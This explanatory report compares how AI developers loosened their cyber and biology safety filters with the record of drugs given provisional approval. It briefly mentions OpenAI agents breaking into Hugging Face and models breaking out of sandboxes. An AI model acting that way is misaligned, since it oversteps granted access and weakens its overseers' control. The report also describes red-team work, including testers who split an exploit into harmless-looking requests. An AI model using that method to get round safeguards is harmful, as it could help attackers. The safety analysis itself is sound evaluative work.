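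Anthropic's capability tests gave some support for allowing users to search source code for flaws while continuing to block exploitation. With safeguards off, the model underlying Fable 5.1 found at least a basic flaw in 78.7% of trials on open-source software, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5. Everyone could already use Opus 5 to search source code, so Fable 5.1 added little for an attacker who only wanted to find flaws. The new model had a much larger advantage in exploitation. In a test of exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded in 98% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5.

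That argument may already be weaker for Fable 5.2. In November, Anthropic reported that the underlying model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. A Mozilla engineer said it roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures in scans of Firefox. A developer that allows a task because its new model is no better at it than an older one needs to repeat the comparison with each release.

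Anthropic published much better evidence about missed attacks in September than in August. The classifiers caught essentially every harmful example in its coverage test. Because their scores are already close to 100%, the test can't show further improvement, though it could show a serious decline. Fable 5.1 resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

Outside testers also had little success. The security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. With no successes on the 100 harmful questions, the true success rate on such questions could still be about 3%. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

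Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the safeguards and came closest to beating them. Its testers split an attack into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never gave Fable 5.1 the overall aim. In four sessions they got a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own. If so, these sessions added little risk. They still show why high recall on individual requests is not enough.

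All of these results concern cybersecurity. Anthropic kept the biology safeguards unchanged for Fable 5.1, and Axios' figure of 85% fewer biology interventions in September appears to repeat the August result rather than show a further improvement.

### Fable 5.2 and the three percentages

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests across Anthropic's chat, coding and office products. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, the 55% overall drop implies that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity.

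The three headline cuts in blocking can't be multiplied together because they cover different domains. The 85% cut in August applies only to biology, the 60% cut in September only to cybersecurity, and the 55% cut in November to both. Multiplying them would wrongly suggest that Fable 5.2 blocks 97% less than Fable 5 did at launch. A programmer whose debugging request triggers the cybersecurity filter, for example, gets no benefit from the August improvement to the biology filter.

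Multiplying the figures within one subject makes more sense. Biology blocks would fall to 15% × 60%, or 9% of the launch level, and cyber blocks to 40% × 40%, or 16%. But the units differ, because Anthropic counted fallbacks across its products in August, interventions per coding session in September and blocks in early tests in November. Usage may differ too, because people ask a better model harder questions and stop asking those it always refuses.

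The baseline for the cybersecurity filter is also uncertain, because Anthropic made the filter stricter in July. If it blocked 100 requests a day at launch and 150 after the July change, a 60% cut from 150 would leave 60, which is only 40% below the launch level. Anthropic wrote in September that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, so the July increase had been more than reversed. But the size of the improvement since June depends on which version Anthropic used for comparison.

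Anthropic said Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as Fable 5.1's, but Pogorelec's account includes only the lower block rate, not the miss rate. It also doesn't separate the effects of a better classifier, a higher threshold and a shorter list. Fable 5.2 did keep the main restrictions, still blocking penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences), exploit writing and most biology research.

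### The data retention rule

Anthropic also relaxed a safeguard that doesn't involve classifiers. From 9 June it required businesses using Fable 5 to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days. According to Anthropic's help page, the rule affected only organisations with a zero-retention arrangement, under which a provider discards data after processing it. Anthropic already retained consumers' conversations.

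The rule was meant to catch attacks that can't be detected from any single request. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quoted an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or security tools in another. Each question could be innocent, but together they may point to an attack. The testers at Trajectory Labs exploited a similar gap when they split a task across new conversations.

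Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found data retention hard to accept. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a replacement that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems still look for misuse across sessions, but they send any warnings to the customer. Nobody at Anthropic reads these warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out, so the customer has to provide staff to investigate them. This should work against someone who has stolen an employee's password, but less well if the customer is the attacker.

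The replacement was not ready, however, so Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from later that autumn and gave eligible customers zero retention on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. This made Anthropic less able to detect slow attacks from those accounts, although its classifiers still checked requests as they arrived. The added risk may be small, since large banks are unlikely to be planning cyberattacks. But Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that it had seen people misuse stolen business credentials, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring.

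PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* attributed this change to customer pushback, and OpenAI had previewed a rival system that didn't retain data two weeks earlier. Better precision can't explain the change, because a developer confident that 30 days of data were essential would have kept the rule until the new system worked. Either Anthropic thought these customers were safe enough to exempt, or it accepted some additional risk to keep them.

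### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI's cyber safeguards mostly became stricter. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had strengthened them at every launch since February, when it released its first model with a High cyber rating. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity and improved coverage of universal jailbreaks that automated attackers had found. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into training the model to refuse and detecting misuse across conversations.

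OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may overstate the improvement. OpenAI explained that attacker models had written a similar set of test prompts to defeat its earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes the high score more convincing. The tests also left out the classifiers that protect the model in actual use.

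Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. This fits the earlier formula, since a request from such an account is more likely to be harmful. Limiting the stricter boundary to these accounts spares most users some needless refusals, although an innocent user whom OpenAI wrongly flags gets worse service.

Like Anthropic in June, OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to "create more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and promised to keep adjusting them. The safeguards can interrupt long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, because OpenAI also monitors Astra for actions the model takes without authorisation. The standard version refuses advanced cyber work, including demonstrations of exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

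The system card's change log up to 29 September lists corrected test results and new products, but no relaxation of the cyber safeguards. The log covers less than four weeks, whereas Anthropic took about 12 weeks to narrow Fable's cyber filter.

OpenAI had also waited before releasing Astra. It paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. Astra still needed broad safeguards after the delay, because a few weeks of extra work may improve a filter without making it precise enough for a model that can attack well-protected systems on its own.

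### Relaxing safeguards for vetted users

Both companies relaxed safeguards more for people they had vetted than for the public. Anthropic's August update still blocked professional biologists, but by 1 September its Life Sciences Verification Program was offering them Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, and reported that Anthropic had recently expanded both verification programmes. For a virologist whose employer qualifies, this access is a much bigger change than any percentage change for Fable.

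Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, has two tiers. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI recommended the Blue tier to most defenders, for work such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and responding to incidents. The Red tier gives access to models trained specifically for security tasks, including testing whether an exploit works. CyberScoop reported that one of these models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is less likely to refuse dual-use requests.

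OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, three days after it had delayed Astra over hacking concerns. The Next Web argued that this looked like a reversal but wasn't, because only vetted defenders could use the new model. Defenders needed a less restricted model because many were running into high refusal rates across the leading ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). For advanced work with Astra, OpenAI started with an even smaller group of testers and planned to widen access once it was confident it had found "the right calibration".

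Vetting helps only while the vetted person controls the account, and the stolen credentials that Anthropic described are especially dangerous when an account has fewer restrictions. Vetting can also exclude small organisations that lack the time or staff to apply. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI tried to reach some of them by offering the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use, along with Daybreak access and technical help (*Daybreak for frontline defenders*).

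Anthropic also widened access without letting more people direct the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only particular outputs, such as a security alert or a patch. Anthropic's Claude Security product scans code and suggests repairs for a person to review, and all of the company's enterprise customers can use it without joining the cyber programme. An attacker could still learn something by scanning code that someone else maintains, but couldn't use the product to plan and carry out an attack.

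### Commercial pressure and better filters

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to block less. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra, and observers expected Anthropic to file to go public that month. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quoted the company as saying it was responding to customer feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards."

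The evidence also supports Anthropic's explanation that its filters became more precise. In September, Anthropic showed fewer blocks on defensive work alongside strong results against attackers. It kept blocking professional biology research on Fable, even though drug companies would presumably pay well for that use, and it accepted more needless blocks on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5. If it cared only about keeping customers, it would probably have loosened those restrictions too.

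Commercial pressure can lead to better filters, because customer complaints give a company a reason to spend money on precision. But raising the threshold for blocking requests would please those customers just as much and cost almost nothing, and the people harmed as a result may never learn the cause. If precision improved, the new classifier should catch at least as many of the same harmful requests as the old one, under the same list of forbidden tasks, whereas a higher threshold should let more of them through.

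Anthropic came close to showing this for cybersecurity in September, although it changed the list at the same time. For the biology update it published only its general assurance, so precision remains a plausible explanation, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic could make that possible by running both classifiers on the same set of harmful requests and publishing the two miss rates, without revealing the requests. It could also report separately how many blocks disappeared because it had decided to permit the task.

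## What became of drugs approved on provisional evidence

Outsiders can check what happened to a provisionally approved drug more easily than they can check whether Anthropic's filters became more precise. Regulators publish the dates when they grant each provisional approval and when they make it permanent or end it. Researchers have used these records to follow several hundred US approvals and a smaller number of European ones. The FDA has made most of the older US approvals permanent, though not always with evidence that the drug helps patients live longer or better.

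*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. It counted uses instead of drugs, because the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease in particular patients and may approve one drug for several uses. Forty-six of the uses were approved from 2013 to 2017, so companies had had more than five years to finish their confirmatory trials. *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty* (Hayes, 2024) gives the results as of mid-2023.

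| Outcome | Uses |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval: longer life and better quality of life | 7 |
| Converted: longer life only | 7 |
| Converted: better quality of life only | 6 |
| Converted: neither | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still provisional after a median of 6.3 years | 7 |

By the FDA's standard, 29 of the 46 uses (63%) succeeded. Only 20 (43%) met the researchers' standard, which was longer life or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. If all seven pending uses met that standard, the total would rise to 27 (59%). It could go higher only if later trials also found a benefit for some of the others.

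### Confirming a drug without evidence of longer life

*The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (Patterson et al., 2024) reports that the FDA defines clinical benefit broadly, as a positive effect that is "clinically meaningful in the context of a given disease". The FDA can therefore convert an accelerated approval to a regular one even when the drug has not extended patients' lives.

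Liu and colleagues looked at the evidence behind all 48 conversions in their larger sample. The percentages in *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a summary by the American Association for Cancer Research, imply that 19 of the 48 rested on longer survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies), and 7 on response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink). The FDA converted the remaining approval although the confirmatory trial was negative.

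Suppose a drug shrinks tumours in 40% of patients in a trial with no comparison group, and the FDA grants it accelerated approval. In a later trial, patients taking the drug go eight months before their cancer grows, compared with five months on an older treatment, but both groups live for about 20 months. The FDA may decide that the three-month delay is a benefit in itself and convert the accelerated approval to a regular one.

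That can be reasonable, because in a slow-growing cancer a trial may need many years to detect a difference in survival. Patients in the comparison group may also switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides its effect on how long they live. For this reason, Cliff recommended that trials in less aggressive cancers collect thorough data on quality of life. But a delay in tumour growth does not reliably predict longer survival or better quality of life. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between such measures and these outcomes as weak to moderate.

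Conversions that rest on response rate are harder to defend. Hayes reported that the FDA based none of its 28 conversions from 2013 to 2020 on response rate, but 7 of 19 from 2021 to 2023. A second trial of tumour shrinkage can give a more reliable estimate of how many patients respond, but it can't settle whether shrinkage helps them, which is why the approval was provisional. The FDA says it has also accepted response rates for traditional approval in some rare cancers and where a randomised trial was impractical. But Cliff told AACR that once the FDA converts an approval, it loses much of its power to withdraw the drug or make the company finish further trials.

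The confirmatory trial may also involve different patients. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval covered a different use from the provisional one, and in 18 of these it covered patients at an earlier stage of treatment. The FDA says that patients may not want to join a trial where they might get a placebo when they can already get the drug from their doctor. Companies therefore often test it in people who have had fewer previous treatments. A good result in this group is useful, but neither a good nor a bad result directly shows whether the drug helps the sicker patients for whom the FDA first approved it.

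### Other US drugs and the European record

Longer studies of US cancer drugs give similar proportions. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 uses approved from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to full approval, 31 had lost approval and 34 were still provisional. *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the programme, covers all 344 accelerated approvals up to December 2024, including those for other diseases.

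Outside cancer, how often provisional approvals became permanent depends heavily on the period. In *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, Omae, Onishi and colleagues (2022) found that 43 of the 57 approvals granted from 1992 to 2018 had become permanent. HIV drugs accounted for 23 of the 57. Companies tested these drugs by measuring the virus in patients' blood, and most of the confirmatory trials used laboratory measures again, so they could finish relatively quickly.

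A failed trial rarely ended an approval in this group. For eight uses, a confirmatory trial did not show that the drug worked. Three of those approvals became permanent because other trials succeeded. Only one was withdrawn because of the failure, which took 136 months (more than 11 years). Companies gave up three other uses for reasons unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

The newer group outside cancer is quite different, with 12 vaccines and 11 drugs for neurological diseases among its 50 products. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports on a study of this group that Liu and others published in 2025. The FDA had converted 19 of the 50 approvals to full approval, 10 of them on surrogate measures. For seven products, it accepted the same measure for full approval as it had for provisional approval.

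*Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) followed 26 cancer medicines that received conditional marketing authorisation. By the end of March 2025, ten had a standard authorisation, two had left the market and 14 were still conditional. The conditional authorisations were based on thin evidence: 26 of the 28 main studies had no comparison group, and the median study measured effectiveness in about 100 patients.

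| Approvals | Number | Converted | Withdrawn | Still provisional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer, 1992–2022 (*Predictors of withdrawal*) | 167 | 102 (61%) | 31 (19%) | 34 (20%) |
| US cancer, 2012–2020 (Naci and colleagues) | 90 | 51 (57%) | 16 (18%) | 23 (26%) |
| US outside cancer, 1992–2018 (Omae and colleagues) | 57 | 43 (75%) | 4 (7%) | 10 (18%) |
| US outside cancer, 2013–2024 (AJMC) | 50 | 19 (38%) | 3 (6%) | 28 (56%) |
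| All US, 1992–2024 (Friends of Cancer Research) | 344 | 189 (55%) | 45 (13%) | 110 (32%) |
| EU cancer, 2017–2022 (Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues) | 26 | 10 (38%) | 2 (8%) | 14 (54%) |

Approvals that are still provisional are mainly so because they are recent. In the count of all US approvals, 87 of the 110 still pending were less than about five years old. In Europe, ten of the 14 medicines still conditional had obligations that were not yet due, but the other four had passed the last deadline set at authorisation.

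Leaving out the pending approvals makes the record look better. Of the 167 US cancer uses, 77% of those with a final outcome had their approvals made permanent. That figure probably overstates how many of the rest will succeed, because successful drugs tend to reach a decision sooner than unsuccessful ones.

Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues also found that only 3 of the 18 medicines they could score offered substantial benefit on a European Society for Medical Oncology scale. They scored the evidence available at authorisation, so the result shows how weak the first studies were rather than how the medicines turned out.

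Withdrawals have been rare in Europe. Of the two cancer medicines, belantamab mafodotin lost its authorisation after a recommendation not to renew it, and pralsetinib's maker asked to withdraw it. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* describes conditional authorisations as reversible in principle but hardly ever in practice. Its example is ataluren, which was then still on sale for more than €200,000 a year, although later trials had not shown conclusively that it worked.

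### How long the decisions take

Among the 167 US cancer uses, the median time from provisional to regular approval was 3.1 years, and the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years. Gautam Mehta of the FDA told The Cancer Letter (2022) that the time to confirm a benefit in cancer had ranged from half a year to over 17 years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examined 23 withdrawn US uses that the FDA had first approved without a comparison group. They stayed on the market for an average of five years, with a range of 1.3 to 10.1 years.

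Other groups of drugs look slower than US cancer drugs. Omae and colleagues put the median time to regular approval outside cancer at 4.4 years, and Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues put the median time to a final decision on European cancer medicines at 4.5 years. But the United States may be less far ahead than it seems, because these two figures allow for drugs that are still waiting, whereas the US cancer figures cover only drugs that have reached an outcome. For example, if five drugs took 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years and another five are still waiting after six years, the median for the finished drugs is three years, but more than half of all ten took or will take at least five.

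In the EU group, the lung cancer drug alectinib received its standard authorisation in under ten months, while lorlatinib, which treats the same kind of lung cancer, was still conditional after almost six years.

US decisions appear to have become faster. Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, compared cancer drugs from 1992–2013 with those from 2014–2024. The median time to full approval fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years, and the median time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years. Part of this drop may only reflect the shorter follow-up for recent drugs. If the FDA approved a drug in 2021, any decision made by 2024 came within four years, so for recently approved drugs the data include only the fast decisions. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* gives the same warning about its figure for the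 latest decade.

Withdrawals almost certainly sped up. Approvals from 1992 to 2011 that ended in withdrawal had lasted a median of about ten years. At that pace, it is unlikely that 10 of the 46 cancer uses approved from 2013 to 2017 would have been withdrawn by mid-2023, as they were. The trend for conversions is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017. But each yearly figure depends on only a few drugs, and a longer wait is an improvement if the company uses it to run a better trial.

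### What patients gained

The FDA says accelerated approval has given people life-saving cancer drugs a median of 3.1 years earlier than they would otherwise have had them. This matches the median time Mehta gave for confirming a benefit. The FDA therefore seems to assume that without the programme, each successful drug would have arrived on the day the agency actually converted its approval. The figure also leaves out the drugs that never showed a benefit.

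Several groups have tried to count the years of life gained. The largest estimate, about 263,000 life years, comes from a model in Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, which covers 69 treatments approved from 2006 to 2022. Patterson and colleagues at the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research body backed by drug companies, report a range of 148,000 to 368,000 under different assumptions.

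*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used medical records from about 280 US cancer clinics to compare patients who took a provisionally approved drug with similar patients who had received other treatments at the time or up to five years earlier. Survival was significantly better with the provisionally approved drug for 15 of 23 uses and significantly worse for none.

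Naci and colleagues, whose estimate had no such industry backing, studied Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. They worked out how many Medicare patients took each drug between its provisional approval and its conversion to full approval or withdrawal, up to the end of 2020. They then applied survival results from clinical trials to those patients and compared the estimated survival with what older treatments would have achieved.

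| Estimate | Patients | Life years gained | Average per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model presented by Johnson & Johnson | about 911,000 | 263,000 | 3.5 months |
| To and colleagues | 118,107 | 50,848 | 5.2 months |
| Naci and colleagues | 178,708 | 76,164 | 5.1 months |

The totals differ widely, but the averages in the last column are fairly close, and the model with the largest total has the smallest gain per patient. So most of the difference in totals comes from how many patients and years each group counted, and much less from how well they thought the drugs worked. Naci and colleagues criticise the largest estimate because it excluded 47% of eligible uses, took patient numbers from a private database without giving details, and included non-randomised trials.

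Very few patients gained close to the average. In the Medicare study, three approvals accounted for 68% of the life years gained: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for lung cancer, and pemetrexed combined with pembrolizumab and a third drug for lung cancer. The other 87 accounted for the remaining 24,000 life years. Of the 90 approved uses, ten extended patients' lives by at least six months on average, 35 extended them by less, 41 produced no measurable gain, and four seem to have shortened lives.

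Patterson and colleagues object that studies such as the one by Liu and colleagues treat each use as a success or failure and ignore how many people took the drug. The criticism is fair, because Liu and colleagues give nivolumab for melanoma the same weight as a drug that a few hundred people used. A programme that produces three great successes and dozens of disappointments looks poor in a count of drugs, even though it may look good when judged by life years gained.

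Patterson and colleagues also point out that a drug may fail to beat the existing treatment and still work about as well. Such a drug can help patients who can't tolerate the older one. But this is a weaker defence of early approval, because the programme exists to provide treatments that are better than existing ones.

The medical records are less convincing than they first appear. To and three colleagues wrote the study, and three of the four work for the drug company Genentech. Cancer care also improves over time, so patients treated up to five years earlier may have done worse for reasons unrelated to the drugs. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and stage of disease but could not adjust for everything. By the end of the study, four of the 23 uses had lost their approval, yet the records showed a significant improvement in survival or tumour growth for three of these.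 Either the confirmatory trials missed real benefits or, perhaps more likely, the comparison with earlier patients makes drugs look better than they are.

### What early access cost

Naci and colleagues estimate that 30,374 Medicare patients, or 17%, took drugs for uses that later lost their approval. Medicare spent $2.9 billion more on these drugs than it would have spent on the older treatments. The problem grew towards the end of the period, and in 2020 about a quarter of patients with early access received a drug for a use that was later withdrawn.

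Many drugs that did not extend life are still on sale, so counting only withdrawn uses understates the cost. About 86,000 patients, nearly half, took drugs for uses that showed no survival benefit, at an extra cost to Medicare of $11.9 billion. Medicare spent an extra $6.7 billion on the 81,000 patients whose drugs had evidence of longer survival. Another 12,000 patients took drugs whose effect on survival is unknown.

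Early access cost Medicare about $20.1 billion in total, or $263,000 for each year of life gained. US analysts often consider $100,000 to $150,000 good value for a year of life. Melanoma drugs cost about $26,000 per year gained, while breast cancer drugs cost $4.5 million. About 31,000 breast cancer patients gained a total of 1,648 years, an average of about 19 days each.

The breast cancer result is surprising because three of the six uses extended life. But final decisions took 16 months on average for the successful uses and 36 for the unsuccessful ones. Suppose the FDA provisionally approves two drugs, each taken by 1,000 new patients a month. If it confirms the good drug after 16 months and withdraws the useless one after 36, then 16,000 people will have had early access to the good drug and 36,000 to the useless one. Even though half of the approvals succeeded, more than two-thirds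 of the patients took the drug that failed, because the decision to withdraw it took longer.

These figures leave out some harms, expenses and benefits. Naci and colleagues did not count side effects, the cost of treating them, or what patients paid themselves. They also left out quality of life, reasoning that cancer drugs rarely improve it. But Liu and colleagues found better quality of life for 13 of the 46 drug uses they studied, so the omission may matter. Naci and colleagues assumed no survival gain where no data existed, which could understate the drugs' benefit. They also counted survival gains that were not statistically significant, which could overstate it.

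Spending on these drugs also depends on their prices, which the FDA does not set. If Medicare had paid half as much for every provisional drug until its maker proved a benefit, patients would have had the same access and the same months of life at a much lower cost. Naci and colleagues propose lower payments like these, partly to give companies a reason to run good trials. The spending is a better argument against paying full price for unproven drugs than against approving them early. Lower payments would not have reduced the harm to patients who had side effects from a drug that did not help them.

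### If regulators had waited

None of these studies can show what would have happened without provisional approval because, as To and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can go back and run a randomised trial in the same period. Every estimate of the benefit of early access therefore includes a guess about when the drug would otherwise have arrived.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year take a drug and each gains six months of life. The FDA approves it provisionally in January 2020 and grants full approval in January 2023. Early access appears to have added 1,500 life years. But if the drug had not been on sale, more patients might have joined the confirmatory trial to get it, and the trial might have finished a year sooner. In that case, provisional approval added only 1,000 life years. Alternatively, without early sales, the company might have been unable to pay for the trial and abandoned the drug.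 The gain from provisional approval would then continue well beyond 2023, for as long as doctors used the drug.

Naci and colleagues recalculated the cost per year of life with early access limited to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial. It fell from $263,000 to $179,000. This suggests that quicker trials would improve the balance considerably, though it is still a calculation about the same drugs, not an observation of what happens when the FDA waits.

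Waiting for regular approval would not necessarily have produced proof that the drugs extended life either. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that most US approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, and that these also rested on surrogate endpoints. Similarly, between 2009 and 2013, the EMA approved cancer medicines by various routes for 44 uses without any survival data. After a median of 5.4 years, trials had shown longer survival for only three of those uses. Without accelerated approval, the FDA might have approved many of the same drugs a little later, on slightly better evidence of the same kind.

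The cohorts also contain only drugs that regulators accepted. Some of the drugs they turned down might have saved lives, and others would have added to the failures. A regulator that takes chances for desperate patients will have a lower conversion rate than one that accepts only the drugs most likely to succeed, but it may still do more good, so the rate alone can't show which regulator chose better.

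Naci and colleagues note that some people with advanced cancer accept the uncertainty of a provisional approval because they may not live to see the final trial, while others want to know that a drug will help and are willing to wait. Patients can make this choice only if their doctors tell them what is still unknown about the drug, and Naci and colleagues found that US drug labels often don't make these unknowns clear.

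## Whether the promised confirmatory trials get done

The maker of a provisionally approved drug has to run and pay for the confirmatory trial, so whether anyone learns what the drug does for patients depends mostly on the maker. Most companies eventually finish their trials, but some finish years late, and a drug can stay on sale for years after its trial has failed.

### From the deadline to the withdrawal

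The US rules are in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, which Congress amended in December 2022. The FDA must set the conditions for the confirmatory trial by the day it approves a drug. These may include how many patients to enrol, the detailed trial plan and the target completion date. If the agency decides no trial is necessary, it must publish its reasons.

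The company proposes a completion date for the trial and has to justify it. According to FDA draft guidance, the date should reflect how fast the disease progresses, what other treatments are available and how quickly the trial can recruit. For cancer drugs, the agency has said the date should ideally be no later than two to four years after approval, the Pink Sheet reported. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a study of 38 drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017, found that the FDA had allowed a median of 49 months. A company can therefore meet its deadline even if patients wait four years to learn whether the drug works.

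The U.S. Code's *Reports of postmarketing studies* requires the company to report its progress at least every 180 days while the trial runs. Drugs with ordinary approval need only a yearly report. The FDA must publish what the company reports. If the company misses its deadline, the agency must announce this on its website and state whether it found the company's reasons unsatisfactory. The agency may also order the company to tell prescribing doctors what remains unknown about the drug.

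The FDA may withdraw the approval if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the trial fails to show the expected benefit, other evidence shows that the drug hasn't been proven safe and effective, or the company advertises the drug falsely.

The FDA can't easily punish a late trial by withdrawing the drug, because it doesn't yet know whether the drug works and withdrawal might hurt patients, and the company knows this. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, who studied the timing of trials for drugs approved from 2012 to 2021, wrote that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", as HCPLive reported.

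A company may also gain from delaying the trial. Suppose a drug earns $100 million a year in profit and its trial has a 40% chance of ending sales. Each year of delay is then worth $40 million to the company on average. An early success in the trial is worth less than it would be for an unapproved drug, because the company is already selling this one. Success might still persuade more doctors to prescribe the drug and more insurers to pay for it, so a company has some reason to hurry if it is confident in its drug, but much less if it has doubts.

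### What the inspector general found

The US health department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, audited these trials in 2022. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's main drug centre granted from 1992 to 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them still had incomplete trials. Of those, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, including four with trials five to almost twelve years late.

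The late trials made up a third of the unfinished ones but only an eighth of all approvals. Neither fraction measures how often companies run late, because a trial that finished three years behind schedule in 2015 is no longer counted among the unfinished ones. A trial can also run late without the company being negligent. For example, a cancer trial that has to wait for a certain number of deaths takes longer than planned if patients live longer than expected.

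Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. This is the full amount they paid, and some of the drugs may work. It is not comparable with the $20.1 billion that Naci and colleagues calculated for cancer drugs, because their figure included only the extra cost over older treatments.

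For non-cancer drugs, Omae and colleagues found that companies had not fulfilled 17 of 86 required trials (20%). Nine of the finished trials failed to show that the drug worked. The results of five of those nine had not appeared in a journal, so a doctor who relied on the medical literature would have missed them.

A finished trial may also fail to show whether a drug improves outcomes such as survival. For 23 of the 38 drugs in the Medicare and Medicaid spending study, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate endpoint as its main measure. Only 13 had at least one trial designed mainly around an outcome such as survival.

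The HHS inspector general's second report, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), examined how the FDA had approved 24 drugs. Three approvals raised concerns: aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease, eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and Makena, a hormone injection against premature birth. The auditors chose 14 of the drugs at random and the other ten after people they interviewed had complained about them, so the results don't show that one in eight of all accelerated approvals is suspect.

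Eteplirsen shows how a late trial can affect other drugs. The FDA approved it in 2016, overruling its own review team, which thought the drug raised levels of a muscle protein too little to predict any benefit. The head of the agency's drug centre argued that the company would otherwise run out of money for research. The confirmatory trial was due in 2021 but had produced no evidence of benefit by January 2025. By 2021, the FDA had also approved three similar drugs on the same measure. One reviewer doubted that the effect was large enough but felt bound by the earlier decisions. A trial finished on time would have been too late to inform those three approvals, but it could have informed decisions about later drugs of this kind.

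The confirmatory trial for aducanumab was never finished. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 because it removed amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain, and three of the agency's outside advisers resigned in protest. In 2022, Medicare decided to pay for it only for patients in certain clinical trials. Two years later, the maker stopped selling the drug and ended the trial. Medicare's limit on coverage probably did more to get aducanumab off the market than the FDA did, but it didn't show whether the drug helped.

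### Twelve years of Makena

Makena is a synthetic form of progesterone, a hormone that helps sustain pregnancy. Its maker wanted to sell it to women who had had one premature birth. Reviewers at the FDA were doubtful from the start, because the company had only one main trial, which measured births before a certain week of pregnancy instead of the babies' health. The agency told the company to run more trials. The company formally disputed this and lost.

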